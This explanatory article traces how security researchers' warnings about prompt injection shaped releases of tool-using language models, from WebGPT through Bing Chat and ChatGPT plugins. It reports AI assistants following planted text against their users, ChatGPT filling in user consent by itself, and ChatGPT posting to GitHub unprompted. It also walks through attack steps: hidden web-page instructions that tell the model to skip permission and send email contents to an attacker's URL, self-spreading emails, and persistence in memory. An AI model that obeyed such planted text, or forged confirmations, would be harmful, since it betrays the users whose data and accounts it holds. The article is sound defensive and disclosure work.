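# How Security Researchers' Warnings Shaped the Release of Language Models That Use Tools

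## How a language model with tools works and how outside text can redirect it

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes from the text so far which fragment, or token, is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. On its own it can only produce more text. The output of a tool-using language model can also trigger actions by other software, such as fetching a web page, sending an email or running code. Developers have connected models to more and more of this software since 2021, when OpenAI gave its research system WebGPT a web browser. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to other companies' plugins in 2023, and by 2026 several companies offered models that operate a whole computer. Many of these products are agents, meaning that the model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction.

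Security researchers raised essentially the same objection at each stage. A model that reads web pages, emails and files will eventually read text written by an attacker, and that text may change what the model does next. The way the model and its tools are connected explains why this worried researchers and why vendors found it hard to fix.

### The tool loop

The model never runs a tool itself. As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, its documentation for programmers who build on the Claude models, the model emits a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result flows back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for its own models, breaks this into five steps:

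1. An application sends the model a prompt and a list of the tools available.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs. For a question about the weather in Paris, it might name a weather tool and give "Paris" as the location.
3. The application, which is ordinary software, runs the tool.
4. The application sends the output back to the model, together with the tool list, the original question and the model's own call.
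5. The model writes its answer, or makes another call, in which case the cycle starts again.

After a few rounds, the model is working from one long stream of text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier output and whatever the tools returned. The stream also contains descriptions of the tools, which OpenAI inserts into the system message, the part reserved for the most trusted instructions. Anyone who writes a tool's description is therefore adding text to that trusted part, which matters once strangers supply tools too.

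The loop can run without anyone watching. When Anthropic runs the tools on its own servers, as it does for web search, one request can trigger several searches before the application receives anything back.

### Labels that the model may not heed

Developers do label each message in the stream with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks these roles by authority. System messages from OpenAI outrank messages from the developer who built the application, which outrank the user's. Tool output has "No Authority", so the model should use a fetched web page as information and ignore any commands in it unless OpenAI, the developer or the user has told it otherwise. The application sets the labels, so text in a web page cannot simply change the page's label to a higher-ranked one.

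The labels enter the model as more tokens, and training teaches the model to respect them to some degree, but nothing forces it to. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The labels also sort text less neatly than the ranking suggests, because OpenAI says the user role covers what people type and also serves as a catch-all for other data that a developer wants to supply.

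Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal activity of several models to find out what role labels do. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role label and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the label differed, the probe could learn only the label's effect. They then applied the probe to text that real users had written but that the researchers had labelled as tool output. Across four models, the probe put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 per cent and never put "tool" above 20 per cent. The models represent text that sounds like a user's as user text, largely regardless of its label.

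Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, keeping the planted command the same but varying the framing around it. The attack worked 2 per cent of the time when the probe scored the command as least user-like, and 70 per cent when it scored it as most user-like. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate roles better. In another of their tests, ordinary injections failed at least 98 per cent of the time on all but one model. Success rose to between 56 and 70 per cent when the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to tell who is speaking, which would explain why a model can do very well on a standard test and then fail against a new phrasing.

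### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was given as data. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, gave the example of an application meant to translate its input into French. A user's input asks for pirate English instead, and the application produces it. This does little harm, because only the user who asked for the output sees it.

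Indirect prompt injection arrives through content the model fetches, and the attacker and victim are different people. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to deliver it. An attacker can place text on a page that a search engine is likely to retrieve, send it in an email that an assistant will process, or trick someone into copying and pasting it. The text may be invisible to a human reader. The paper compares processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, since the text can determine which tools the model calls next.

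People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into breaking its maker's rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complained that developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to give out a napalm recipe assume it would only embarrass the vendor, so they ignore it in their own products.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

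Willison named prompt injection after an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a SQL command. The database receives a single string, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. The well-known fix is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the slot, so it treats the visitor's text as a value even if the text looks like an instruction.

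A language model has no such slot. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared the two problems in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and data differently, and a good defence against SQL injection enforces that difference. Inside a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can label the data, train the model to give instructions priority or scan for suspicious phrases, but each of these methods tries to add a distinction that the model itself does not make. Two years earlier the NCSC had suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", as the security company Malwarebytes recalled in *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). The newer comparison is more pessimistic, because SQL injection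 turned out to be fixable and prompt injection may never be.

David C prefers another old idea, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its own legitimate permissions on an attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls the language model an "inherently confusable" one and advises developers to assume that some attacks will get through and to limit what the model can then do. Chu (2026) reached a similar diagnosis from 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu traced every surveyed attack on the tool layer to one form of misplaced trust, but was the only person who classified the papers.

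Whether the problem is permanent remains unsettled. David C says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate it. Ye and colleagues attribute it to how current models represent roles, and leave open whether better design and training could give models clear boundaries between roles. A company with a product to release should do much the same thing under either view, because both imply that it currently has no model that can safely read whatever text it is given.

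### One inbox, step by step

An assistant like the hypothetical "Email-Bot" in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) can read new mail, search the rest of the mailbox and send replies. Its owner might ask it for a summary of the morning's messages.

The model calls the mail-reading tool, and ten messages join the stream. Nine are ordinary, but the tenth, written by a stranger, contains a request for the assistant to find recent password-reset emails and forward them to an outside address. If all goes well, the model summarises the ten messages and perhaps mentions that one looks odd. Otherwise, its next output is a search for password resets. The software runs the search and adds the results to the stream. The model then calls the sending tool, and the mail server accepts the call because the assistant has its owner's permission to send mail. The assistant is the confused deputy, so the stranger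 did not need to steal a password to get in or break any software. Sending private data out of a system to an attacker in this way is called exfiltration.

The same email will not work every time, because a model's output varies from run to run, but an attacker can send it repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a one in twenty chance of success, an attacker who sends twenty emails has about a 64 per cent chance that at least one works.

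The theft needed private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta." Removing any one of the three would have prevented the theft.

If the assistant can't reach private data, for example because it works in a separate mailbox that receives only newsletters, the search finds nothing worth stealing. The stranger can still distort the summary or make the assistant send junk in its owner's name.

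If the assistant reads no untrusted content, a planted request never reaches the model. The assistant could, for example, read only messages that its owner wrote. This is the cleanest of the three remedies but the least useful for email, since people use an inbox to receive messages from others. A list of approved senders helps, but an approved sender can still forward a message that contains a planted request.

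Closing the outgoing channel leaves the assistant able to find the password resets but unable to pass them on. Finding every channel is difficult, however. An assistant with no sending tool can still leak the stolen text by loading an image from the web or getting its owner to click a link, because the web address can carry the text to whoever runs the site. An assistant with no outgoing channel can also do damage if it can delete messages. Under Meta's rule, as Conffab reproduced it in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session. The third covers this risk because it includes changing the state of a system as well as communicating with the outside.

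A product can also keep all three ingredients and add user confirmation, which requires a person to approve an action before the system carries it out. Willison recommended this in 2023 as a partial protection, for example by showing the owner an email before sending it. This stops the crude forwarding attack if the owner reads the email. OpenAI warns that too many approval requests can train people to approve everything.

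### How a warning reaches a vendor

Security researchers have an established routine for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The vendor tries to reproduce the problem and rates its severity, often on a standard scale from 0 to 10. Many vendors also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. If the vendor does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* sets a default of 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor before the centre begins planning publication. Before publishing, the centre makes sure that any flaw that needs a CVE, a numbered entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, has one. Researchers who work alone choose their own deadlines, and *Coordinated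 Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide written for them, advises stating the date in the first message and keeping to it.

The routine was developed for flaws that a patch can remove, so it doesn't suit prompt injection well. The vendor has to decide whether a model that followed instructions in a stranger's email has a vulnerability or merely behaved as language models do. If the vendor accepts the report, it can usually fix only part of the problem. By June 2025 Willison had collected dozens of exfiltration attacks on real products, and he noted that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. The models still tended to follow planted text after these fixes. When a customer combines tools from several suppliers, there may be no single vendor able to block the route.

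"Fixed" can therefore mean very different things, and a five-grade response scale helps to compare one case with another. It measures how much of the product the vendor changed, leaving aside how quickly the change came and how well it worked. One warning can earn several grades over time. For a report against the inbox assistant, the grades would look like this:

1. No change: the vendor closes the report as expected behaviour.
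2. A caution to users: the help page gains a line advising people not to connect mailboxes that hold sensitive messages.
3. A patch for the reported route: a researcher shows data leaving through image addresses, and the vendor blocks outside images but leaves links alone.
4. A general control: the assistant can send nothing until its owner approves the message, whatever text prompted it.
5. A feature withheld, delayed or withdrawn: the vendor takes away the sending tool, or launches the assistant without it.

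## Early predictions and Bing Chat, 2021 to April 2023

In December 2021, OpenAI connected a language model to the web but left out most of what a browser can do. The system, WebGPT, was a version of GPT-3 trained to look up answers to questions. It could send queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow links, move around a page and quote from it. The surrounding software ignored any other command, so the model could not fill in a form or post anything. On the response scale, this counts as withholding a feature, although OpenAI did it on its own initiative rather than in response to a report.

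Nakano, Hilton and colleagues warned in *WebGPT* that a model with access to forms could, for example, edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it stumbled on this trick during training, training would probably reinforce it. They rated the risk from WebGPT itself as very low, because it had no way to edit anything and seemed far too weak to find one. They still thought the burden of proof for safety should rise as models became more capable, and they suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that "these risks increase with model capability".

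Members of LessWrong, a forum long interested in the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about whether even this much access was wise. One critic accepted that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was safe but thought that reinforcement learning on the internet was about the worst direction AI could take. A leader of the WebGPT project replied that it aimed to explore truthfulness and ways of overseeing AI. Another defender argued that a model clever enough to be dangerous with internet access would very likely be dangerous without it, so a norm of isolation would give little protection and make any leak catastrophic. OpenAI's reassurance about links also met a practical objection. Web standards treat following a link as harmless, but on many real sites a link can log a user out or delete a file.

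This argument centred on what a model might do by itself. The WebGPT paper's discussion of web access has the same focus and does not cover the possibility that someone might put instructions for the model in a web page. A theft carried out by planting text for a model to read is therefore weak evidence for OpenAI's 2021 prediction, even though it also involves a capable model with web access.

### The discovery of prompt injection

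In spring 2022, the security company Preamble found that ordinary input could override a developer's instructions to GPT-3. In one test, its staff told the model to label sentences true or false, then added a line telling it to ignore that instruction and give the label they wanted, which it did. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the first email to OpenAI to 3 May and says OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggested mitigations on 19 May. Its timeline lists no further reply from OpenAI, and the company published its account on 22 September.

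By then other people had made the attack famous. Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence into French but followed the instructions in the sentence instead. He then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain instructions meant to trick the model, and the attack still worked. Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September and wrote that Goodside had posted the examples "yesterday". The AI Incident Database's copy of the post (2022) dates the tweet to 12 September, probably because of time zones.

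Preamble has a fair claim to have reported the problem first, but the fuller account comes from *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), a retrospective by its chief executive, and the company sells protection against the attack. He recalls naming the attack "command injection" in a patent application and proposing that models separate trusted from untrusted tokens. He also concedes that it posed no critical threat in 2022, because the models had no tools, memory or internet access.

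Willison initially hoped that model providers would offer a separate slot for data, but by April 2023 he considered this extremely difficult, if not impossible. On 16 September 2022, Willison (2022) made a firmer prediction in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, arguing that a defence that stopped 99 per cent of attacks would still fail because someone would eventually find an attack that got through. He added that developers would have to test their defences from scratch with each new model. On 15 September, Twitter users had hijacked a recruitment start-up's live GPT-3 bot and got it to accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer, though this did no more than embarrass the company.

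### What Greshake and colleagues forecast

In all these cases the attacker was the person typing to the model. The following February, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) worked out what could happen when the attacker was someone else, in *More than you've asked for*. That spring they expanded this paper on indirect prompt injection and retitled it *Not what you've signed up for*.

In their threat model the attacker has no access to the model or to the victim's account, and the victim may be an ordinary user, a programmer or an automated system that processes incoming messages. To test the idea, they built a chat assistant on GPT-3 and gave it simulated tools for searching, reading the current web page, fetching a web address, sending email and reading an address book. The forecasts and the tests behind them were as follows:

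- **Data theft.** Planted text told the assistant to find out the user's real name and pass it to the attacker inside a search query. The models often failed to ask for the name or to send it on. The attack worked better once the researchers made the assistant repeat the command in its own replies, which kept the command in the conversation.
- **Fraud.** A manipulated assistant could persuade its user to reveal personal details or follow a malicious link. The clearest test of this came later, on Bing Chat.
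- **Self-spreading attacks.** An email instructed the assistant to send the same message to everyone in the address book, and it did. Any recipient whose assistant also read email could then pass the message on.
- **Persistence.** The assistant saved part of the attack in a long-term memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked about the last conversation, when it read the note and fell under the attacker's control again.
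- **Remote control.** The assistant checked the attacker's server for new instructions before answering each question. The researchers found it hard to keep this going over several exchanges and expected better models to make it easier.

They also showed that the planted text could be short. In one test, 34 tokens hidden in an article about Albert Einstein, less than 2 per cent of the model's input, made the model fetch a longer set of instructions from elsewhere. An attempt to influence a programming assistant's suggestions was much less reliable and lost most of its effect in larger programs.

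The data theft test is relevant to OpenAI's reasoning about WebGPT. OpenAI had treated searching and following links as low-risk because they changed nothing on the web, but either one can leak data. That risk didn't apply to WebGPT, which had no private data, but it would apply to an assistant with the same limited browser and access to someone's mailbox.

These tests proved that the attacks were possible but not that they were likely, because the tools returned prepared material and nobody measured a success rate. The GPT-3 model also lacked the training with human feedback that newer chatbots had received, and the researchers said it was unclear whether such training would help. They did predict that larger models that could handle more text would become better at following instructions, including planted ones.

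### The demonstration on Bing Chat

Microsoft had just released Bing Chat, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. In a preview version of the Edge browser, users could let it read the page they had open. Greshake's team got access to it after publishing their paper and had a working attack within days; Willison (2023) linked to their demonstration on 1 March.

The researchers put instructions on a web page in text of zero size, invisible to human visitors. When a user opened the page and chatted with Bing Chat in the sidebar, the instructions made it secretly try to learn the user's name and get them to click a link containing it. Greshake told Vice, in *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, that an attacker did not need to control the whole site and could put the instructions in a comment on someone else's page. In another version, the chatbot posed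 as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and asked for credit card details. The user still had to type in the information, so the researchers had not shown that the chatbot could steal it unaided.

The expanded paper reported more tests on Bing Chat, which the researchers ran with files on their own computers so that the public would not come across them. The chatbot denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and it followed a command that the researchers had encoded to disguise it. Many of the attacks worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. Greshake and colleagues suspected that Microsoft filtered what users typed and what the chatbot answered, but not the pages it read.

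Microsoft told Vice that it was "taking appropriate action", that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge, and that customers should be careful with sensitive information. It also stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's hosting service, where the researchers had published their demonstration. On the response scale, these actions count as a caution to users and a patch for the reported route. Bing Chat could still read other open pages, so an attacker could use a different host.

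Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, acknowledged to MIT Technology Review in April 2023 that there was "no silver bullet at this point" for the problem (*Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*). He would not say whether his team had found evidence of indirect prompt injection before Bing Chat launched, so it is unclear whether Microsoft accepted the risk or overlooked it. Microsoft later fixed a separate flaw in how Bing Chat handled images, about two months after receiving the report, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*.

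The demonstration also prompted two opposing forecasts about defences. Greshake told Vice that Bing would probably have to become less useful until research offered stronger guarantees. OpenAI was more hopeful. On 1 March its developers wrote that a new message format, which labelled the source of each piece of text, offered "an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections".

### Email assistants and plugins

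By April, developers were giving models many more tools, and OpenAI had announced plugins for ChatGPT. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told MIT Technology Review that connecting chatbots to the internet would be "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University had already tried a harmless version of the attack. He added a line in white text to his online biography asking Bing to mention a cow. The AI later wrote in a biography of him that he had unfortunately won no awards for his work with cows.

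Willison set out more specific scenarios on 14 April. A programmer had built a voice assistant that could search his email and send replies. Willison asked what it would do with an email containing instructions to forward the three most interesting recent messages to a stranger and then delete them. He also expected companies to hide instructions on their websites for AI search engines to favour their products in comparisons.

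Willison's main concern was the number of ways plugins could be combined. He had written one that let ChatGPT query a user's database. If the user also installed an email plugin, a stranger could send an email instructing ChatGPT to fetch customer records and put them in a link with an inviting label for the user to click. Willison got ChatGPT to build such a link, but he typed the request himself and did not test sending it by email. He gave OpenAI credit for running its own browsing and code tools separately from other companies' plugins, presumably to prevent such attacks.

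The same day, the Financial Times published *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), about the roughly 50 people whom OpenAI had hired to look for dangers in GPT-4 before its release. Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of them, and they shared a concern about plugins. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, feared that people would end up "out of the loop" and asked what would happen if a chatbot could post private information online, access a bank account or send the police to someone's house. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia, worried about giving the model internet access at all. Heather Frase of Georgetown University expected the risks to grow as more people used the technology, and wanted a public register of incidents. OpenAI replied that it had tested plugins before launch.

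The testers had seen the product more closely than most outside researchers, but their comments to the newspaper were less precise than Willison's scenarios. Hendrycks did not say whether the chatbot would act by mistake, for a malicious user, or on instructions planted by a stranger, and each case requires a different safeguard.

### The predictions in a form that can be scored

Tramèr's "disaster" and Hendrycks's questions are too vague to score, but most of the other predictions can be tested. A prediction about an attack can come true when a researcher makes the attack work on a product that people use, or when a criminal uses it on a victim. A researcher's success shows that the forecasters understood the technology, but only attacks on real victims show that they were also right about the danger.

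| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | What would fulfil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Nakano and colleagues | The risks of live web access grow with capability | Stronger models misuse web access more seriously than weaker ones, with no attacker involved |
| September 2022 | Willison | A defence that stops 99 per cent of injections will still fail | Attackers get past a defence that had scored that well in tests |
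| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Data theft | Planted text makes an assistant send private data to an attacker |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Fraud | Planted text makes an assistant trick its user out of money or personal details |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Self-spreading attacks | One user's assistant passes the text to another's, which passes it on again |
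| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Persistence | Text from one session redirects the assistant in a later, fresh session |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Remote control | An assistant repeatedly collects new orders from an attacker's server |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Better models follow planted instructions more reliably | The same attacks succeed more often on newer models without added defences |
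| March 2023 | Greshake, in Vice | Bing becomes less useful for the sake of security | Microsoft removes or restricts page reading because of injection |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, in Vice | Labelling the source of text helps to solve injection | A model that relies on labels withstands determined outside testers |
| April 2023 | Willison | Email assistants obey strangers | An incoming email makes an assistant forward or delete its owner's messages |
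| April 2023 | Willison | Plugins become dangerous in combination | Text that arrives through one plugin extracts data through another |
| April 2023 | Frase, in Murgia | Risks grow with the number of users | Recorded incidents increase as use spreads |

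## ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023, three weeks before its red-teamers voiced their worries to the Financial Times. A plugin let ChatGPT use another company's service during a conversation. The first partners included the travel site Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and Zapier, which links email, file storage and many other programs.

OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), disclosed some of what the company had learned from the red team before releasing plugins to customers. Without safeguards, plugins could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received.

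### What OpenAI built and what it left to developers

OpenAI ran two of the plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter, and set firm technical limits on both. At first, it also limited who could use plugins.

- **Browsing.** The browser could make only GET requests, the kind that fetch a page, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that this reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. The browser also ran separately from the rest of OpenAI's systems and showed users which sites it had visited.
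- **Running code.** The code interpreter ran the model's Python programs in a sealed environment with no internet access. OpenAI accepted that this made the tool less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff".
- **Gradual rollout.** OpenAI began with a small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waiting list, and planned to admit more people as it learned.

OpenAI explicitly linked the gradual rollout to the red team's findings. Their influence on the browser is less clear, since WebGPT had worked under a similar limit in 2021.

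Other companies' plugins were less restricted. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) describes how OpenAI and the developers divided the work. A developer ran the plugin on its own server and gave OpenAI a description of it for the model to read. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them in its store. Developers were responsible for their servers and logins, and had to build a step for the user to confirm any request that might alter the user's data.

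All the plugins a user had switched on shared one conversation because OpenAI wanted them to work together, for example to book a flight and then a hotel. But sharing a conversation also meant that text fetched by one plugin was part of the model's input when it decided whether to call another.

### From a web page to the mailbox

OpenAI began releasing browsing and plugins more widely on 12 May 2023, according to *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4* (Losey, 2023). Within days, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had hidden instructions in the transcript of a YouTube video. He reported that ChatGPT followed them when a plugin fetched the transcript for a summary. Losey found the report hard to believe and set out to test it.

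Most demonstrations up to then had been pranks, such as making a chatbot talk like a pirate. Rehberger then noticed a more serious problem, which he described in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. When ChatGPT opened a certain web page, text on the page made it start a flight search through the Expedia plugin that the user had not requested. An unwanted flight search does little damage, so he looked for a more powerful plugin and found Zapier's. Users of that plugin could let ChatGPT read their email through OAuth, a standard way to give one service access to an account on another without sharing the password.

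His demonstration combined Zapier with WebPilot, a plugin that reads web pages:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page. Anyone who can add text to the page can do this, not only its owner.
2. The victim asks ChatGPT to read the page, and WebPilot fetches it.
3. The model follows the instructions and calls Zapier, which returns the victim's latest email.
4. The model summarises the email in 20 words and attaches the summary to a web address that the attacker controls.
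5. The model has WebPilot open that address, which delivers the summary to the attacker's server.

ChatGPT sometimes paused to ask for permission, so the planted text also said that it did not need to ask.

Rehberger published a screenshot on 19 May but held back the planted text. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (2023) called it the first working example he had seen of an injection that extracted private data through ChatGPT plugins. Five weeks earlier, Willison had predicted that plugins would become dangerous in combination. Rehberger had now shown this on a product that people used, though not against a real victim. OpenAI's GET-only rule did not apply to WebPilot, and the rule would have allowed the last step anyway. *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that instructions hidden in PDF files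 could also hijack a conversation.

Rehberger called the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after an old attack on web browsers called cross-site request forgery. In the browser version, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a command to another site or device, such as one that changes the settings of the visitor's home router. The browser is a confused deputy. The attacker normally cannot see the reply, so the main danger is from commands that change something. ChatGPT could read the reply and pass it on, so even a plugin that could only look things up was dangerous.

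Zapier responded promptly by requiring users to confirm actions and checking that each confirmation came from the user. Rehberger explained that a simple link in the chat would not have been enough, because an attacker could have told ChatGPT to follow it. On the response scale, Zapier's change was a general control, since it did not depend on recognising Rehberger's particular attack, but it protected only Zapier's plugin. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to stop plugins from calling one another by default and to show users what data each plugin was about to receive.

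### The confirmation rule and Chat with Code

In June, OpenAI acknowledged the problem while announcing function calling, which let developers connect its models to tools in their own applications. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4* quotes the company's statement that a "proof-of-concept exploit" showed how untrusted tool output could make a model take unintended actions. OpenAI advised developers to use trusted data sources and to ask users before doing anything with real-world effects.

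OpenAI also published a rule that plugins listed in its store must require user confirmation before taking an action. A reply in *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, a thread by the developer Dariel on OpenAI's forum, quotes the rule, and it gives Zapier as an example to follow. Rehberger felt "slightly responsible" for the rule, which the mention of Zapier makes plausible.

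Developers found it hard to comply. In *Implementing User Confirmation Flow in ChatGPT Plugin*, another thread on the forum, one developer described adding a field for the user's consent to the plugin's requests. The developer told ChatGPT to leave the field blank unless the user typed one of a few set phrases, such as "go for it", but ChatGPT sometimes filled in the phrase on its own. The developer eventually got better results by making the field compulsory and listing the permitted phrases, but someone else who tried this found that ChatGPT still supplied the consent itself.

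Nobody was attacking these plugins, but they show why a confirmation that passes through the model offers little protection against prompt injection. The model might forge the confirmation by mistake or because an attacker told it to. Zapier itself checked the confirmation, which avoided this problem. OpenAI controlled the ChatGPT window, so it could have checked confirmations for every plugin at once.

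Rehberger next examined how well OpenAI enforced its rule. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably could access users' accounts or data. He tested only a few over several weeks and found other plugins that a malicious web page could hijack, but his count doesn't show how many were vulnerable.

The Chat with Code plugin connected ChatGPT to GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects. Rehberger built a web page that made ChatGPT switch all of a user's private projects to public. An attacker could use the same method to steal private code or create projects in the user's name. OpenAI had approved the plugin even though it didn't ask users to confirm these actions.

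Rehberger said he had contacted OpenAI about these issues at least four times over a few months, with "little to no success or feedback". OpenAI had also declined to fix a separate leak through images that he reported that April. He also wrote to plugin developers, but some never answered and some contact addresses no longer worked.

A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue, a public note on a project, to GitHub "by itself", apparently by accident, while the Chat with Code plugin and a link-reading plugin were switched on. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A few hours later, OpenAI finally removed Chat with Code from the plugin store because it didn't ask for confirmation, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*.

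The timing strongly suggests that the publicity prompted the removal, though a user's complaint may have persuaded OpenAI when a researcher's demonstration had not. On the response scale, this was a feature withdrawn, but it affected only one plugin out of hundreds, and Rehberger wrote that others remained vulnerable.

### What a systematic review found

While Rehberger was testing individual plugins, Iqbal and colleagues reviewed all 268 that they found in the store on 6 June 2023. They read each plugin's description and technical specification, then installed and tested the ones that looked risky. They focused mainly on what a plugin's developer could do to users, ChatGPT or other plugins, whereas Rehberger's attacker was an outsider who controlled a web page.

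Iqbal and colleagues counted 27 plugins with the potential to take over a user's account on another service and 35 that could collect excessive personal data. Another 12 could capture requests meant for a different plugin. The researchers did not carry out attacks, and they said these risks might come from bugs or poor design rather than malice.

ChatSSHPlug, a plugin that helped users manage remote computers, asked them to type in their password or private key. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English. Once a user switched AMZPRO on, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. The instruction was harmless, but a malicious developer could have used a plugin's description to tell ChatGPT to collect private information.

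They also tested two plugins that sold products from the beauty shop Tira, one run by the shop and the other by an outside company. When users enabled both plugins and asked for Tira by name, ChatGPT sent the request to the outside company's plugin.

Iqbal and colleagues noted that a single person was reviewing every plugin in the store. They considered submitting malicious plugins to test the review, but decided that the risk to users outweighed what they would learn. They mainly recommended running each plugin in isolation, controlling what passed between plugins, and hosting the plugins' code so that developers could not change it after approval.

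Iqbal and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but said the issues did not "pose a security risk to the platform". The researchers replied that users and plugins were at risk as well as the platform. OpenAI also asked them to report problems with the model itself, such as ignoring instructions, through a separate form, which they did. The maker of at least one plugin had independently told OpenAI about a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it. OpenAI's response counts as "no change" on the response scale.

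### Account takeovers that vendors could fix

OpenAI did fix a flaw that Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, reported in the same period. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) described three kinds of flaw in how plugins used OAuth.

The first flaw was in how ChatGPT installed plugins. When someone installed a plugin, the plugin's website sent them back to ChatGPT with a secret code that completed the installation. ChatGPT did not properly check that the same person had started it. An attacker could therefore obtain a code for a malicious plugin and send a victim a link containing it. Clicking the link would install the plugin without asking for confirmation, and the plugin could then have ChatGPT forward the victim's messages. OAuth, the protocol used for the installation, has a standard defence against this, which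 is a random value that ties the end of the process to its beginning. ChatGPT used such a value, but an attacker could guess it.

The second flaw was in PluginLab, a toolkit that developers had used to build dozens of plugins. Its server gave out the secret code for any account to anyone who supplied the account's ID, which an attacker could calculate from the victim's email address. With the code for an AskTheCode account, a plugin that answers questions about code on GitHub, an attacker could access the victim's private projects without the victim clicking on anything. The third flaw affected several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI. Kesem AI's site did not check where it was sending the secret code, so an attacker could craft a link that sent the victim's code to the attacker's server.

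Salt Labs reported the ChatGPT flaw to OpenAI on 10 July 2023 and the other two to PluginLab and Kesem AI that September. It published its findings on 13 March 2024, after all three companies had fixed their software. PluginLab told Salt Labs it had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw to steal data.

Coordinated disclosure worked as intended in this case, although OpenAI's users waited up to seven and a half months for the fix. Programmers already knew how to repair all three flaws, and none of the repairs involved changing how the model treated text. Isolating plugins from one another, as Iqbal and colleagues proposed, would have required redesigning the product and might have made it less useful.

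### Why OpenAI closed plugins

OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024, less than a week after Salt Labs published, and ended the remaining ones on 9 April. It had decided to phase out plugins before Salt Labs published. In November 2023 OpenAI had introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build, and had removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen. Gizmodo reported on the phase-out before the store for GPTs opened.

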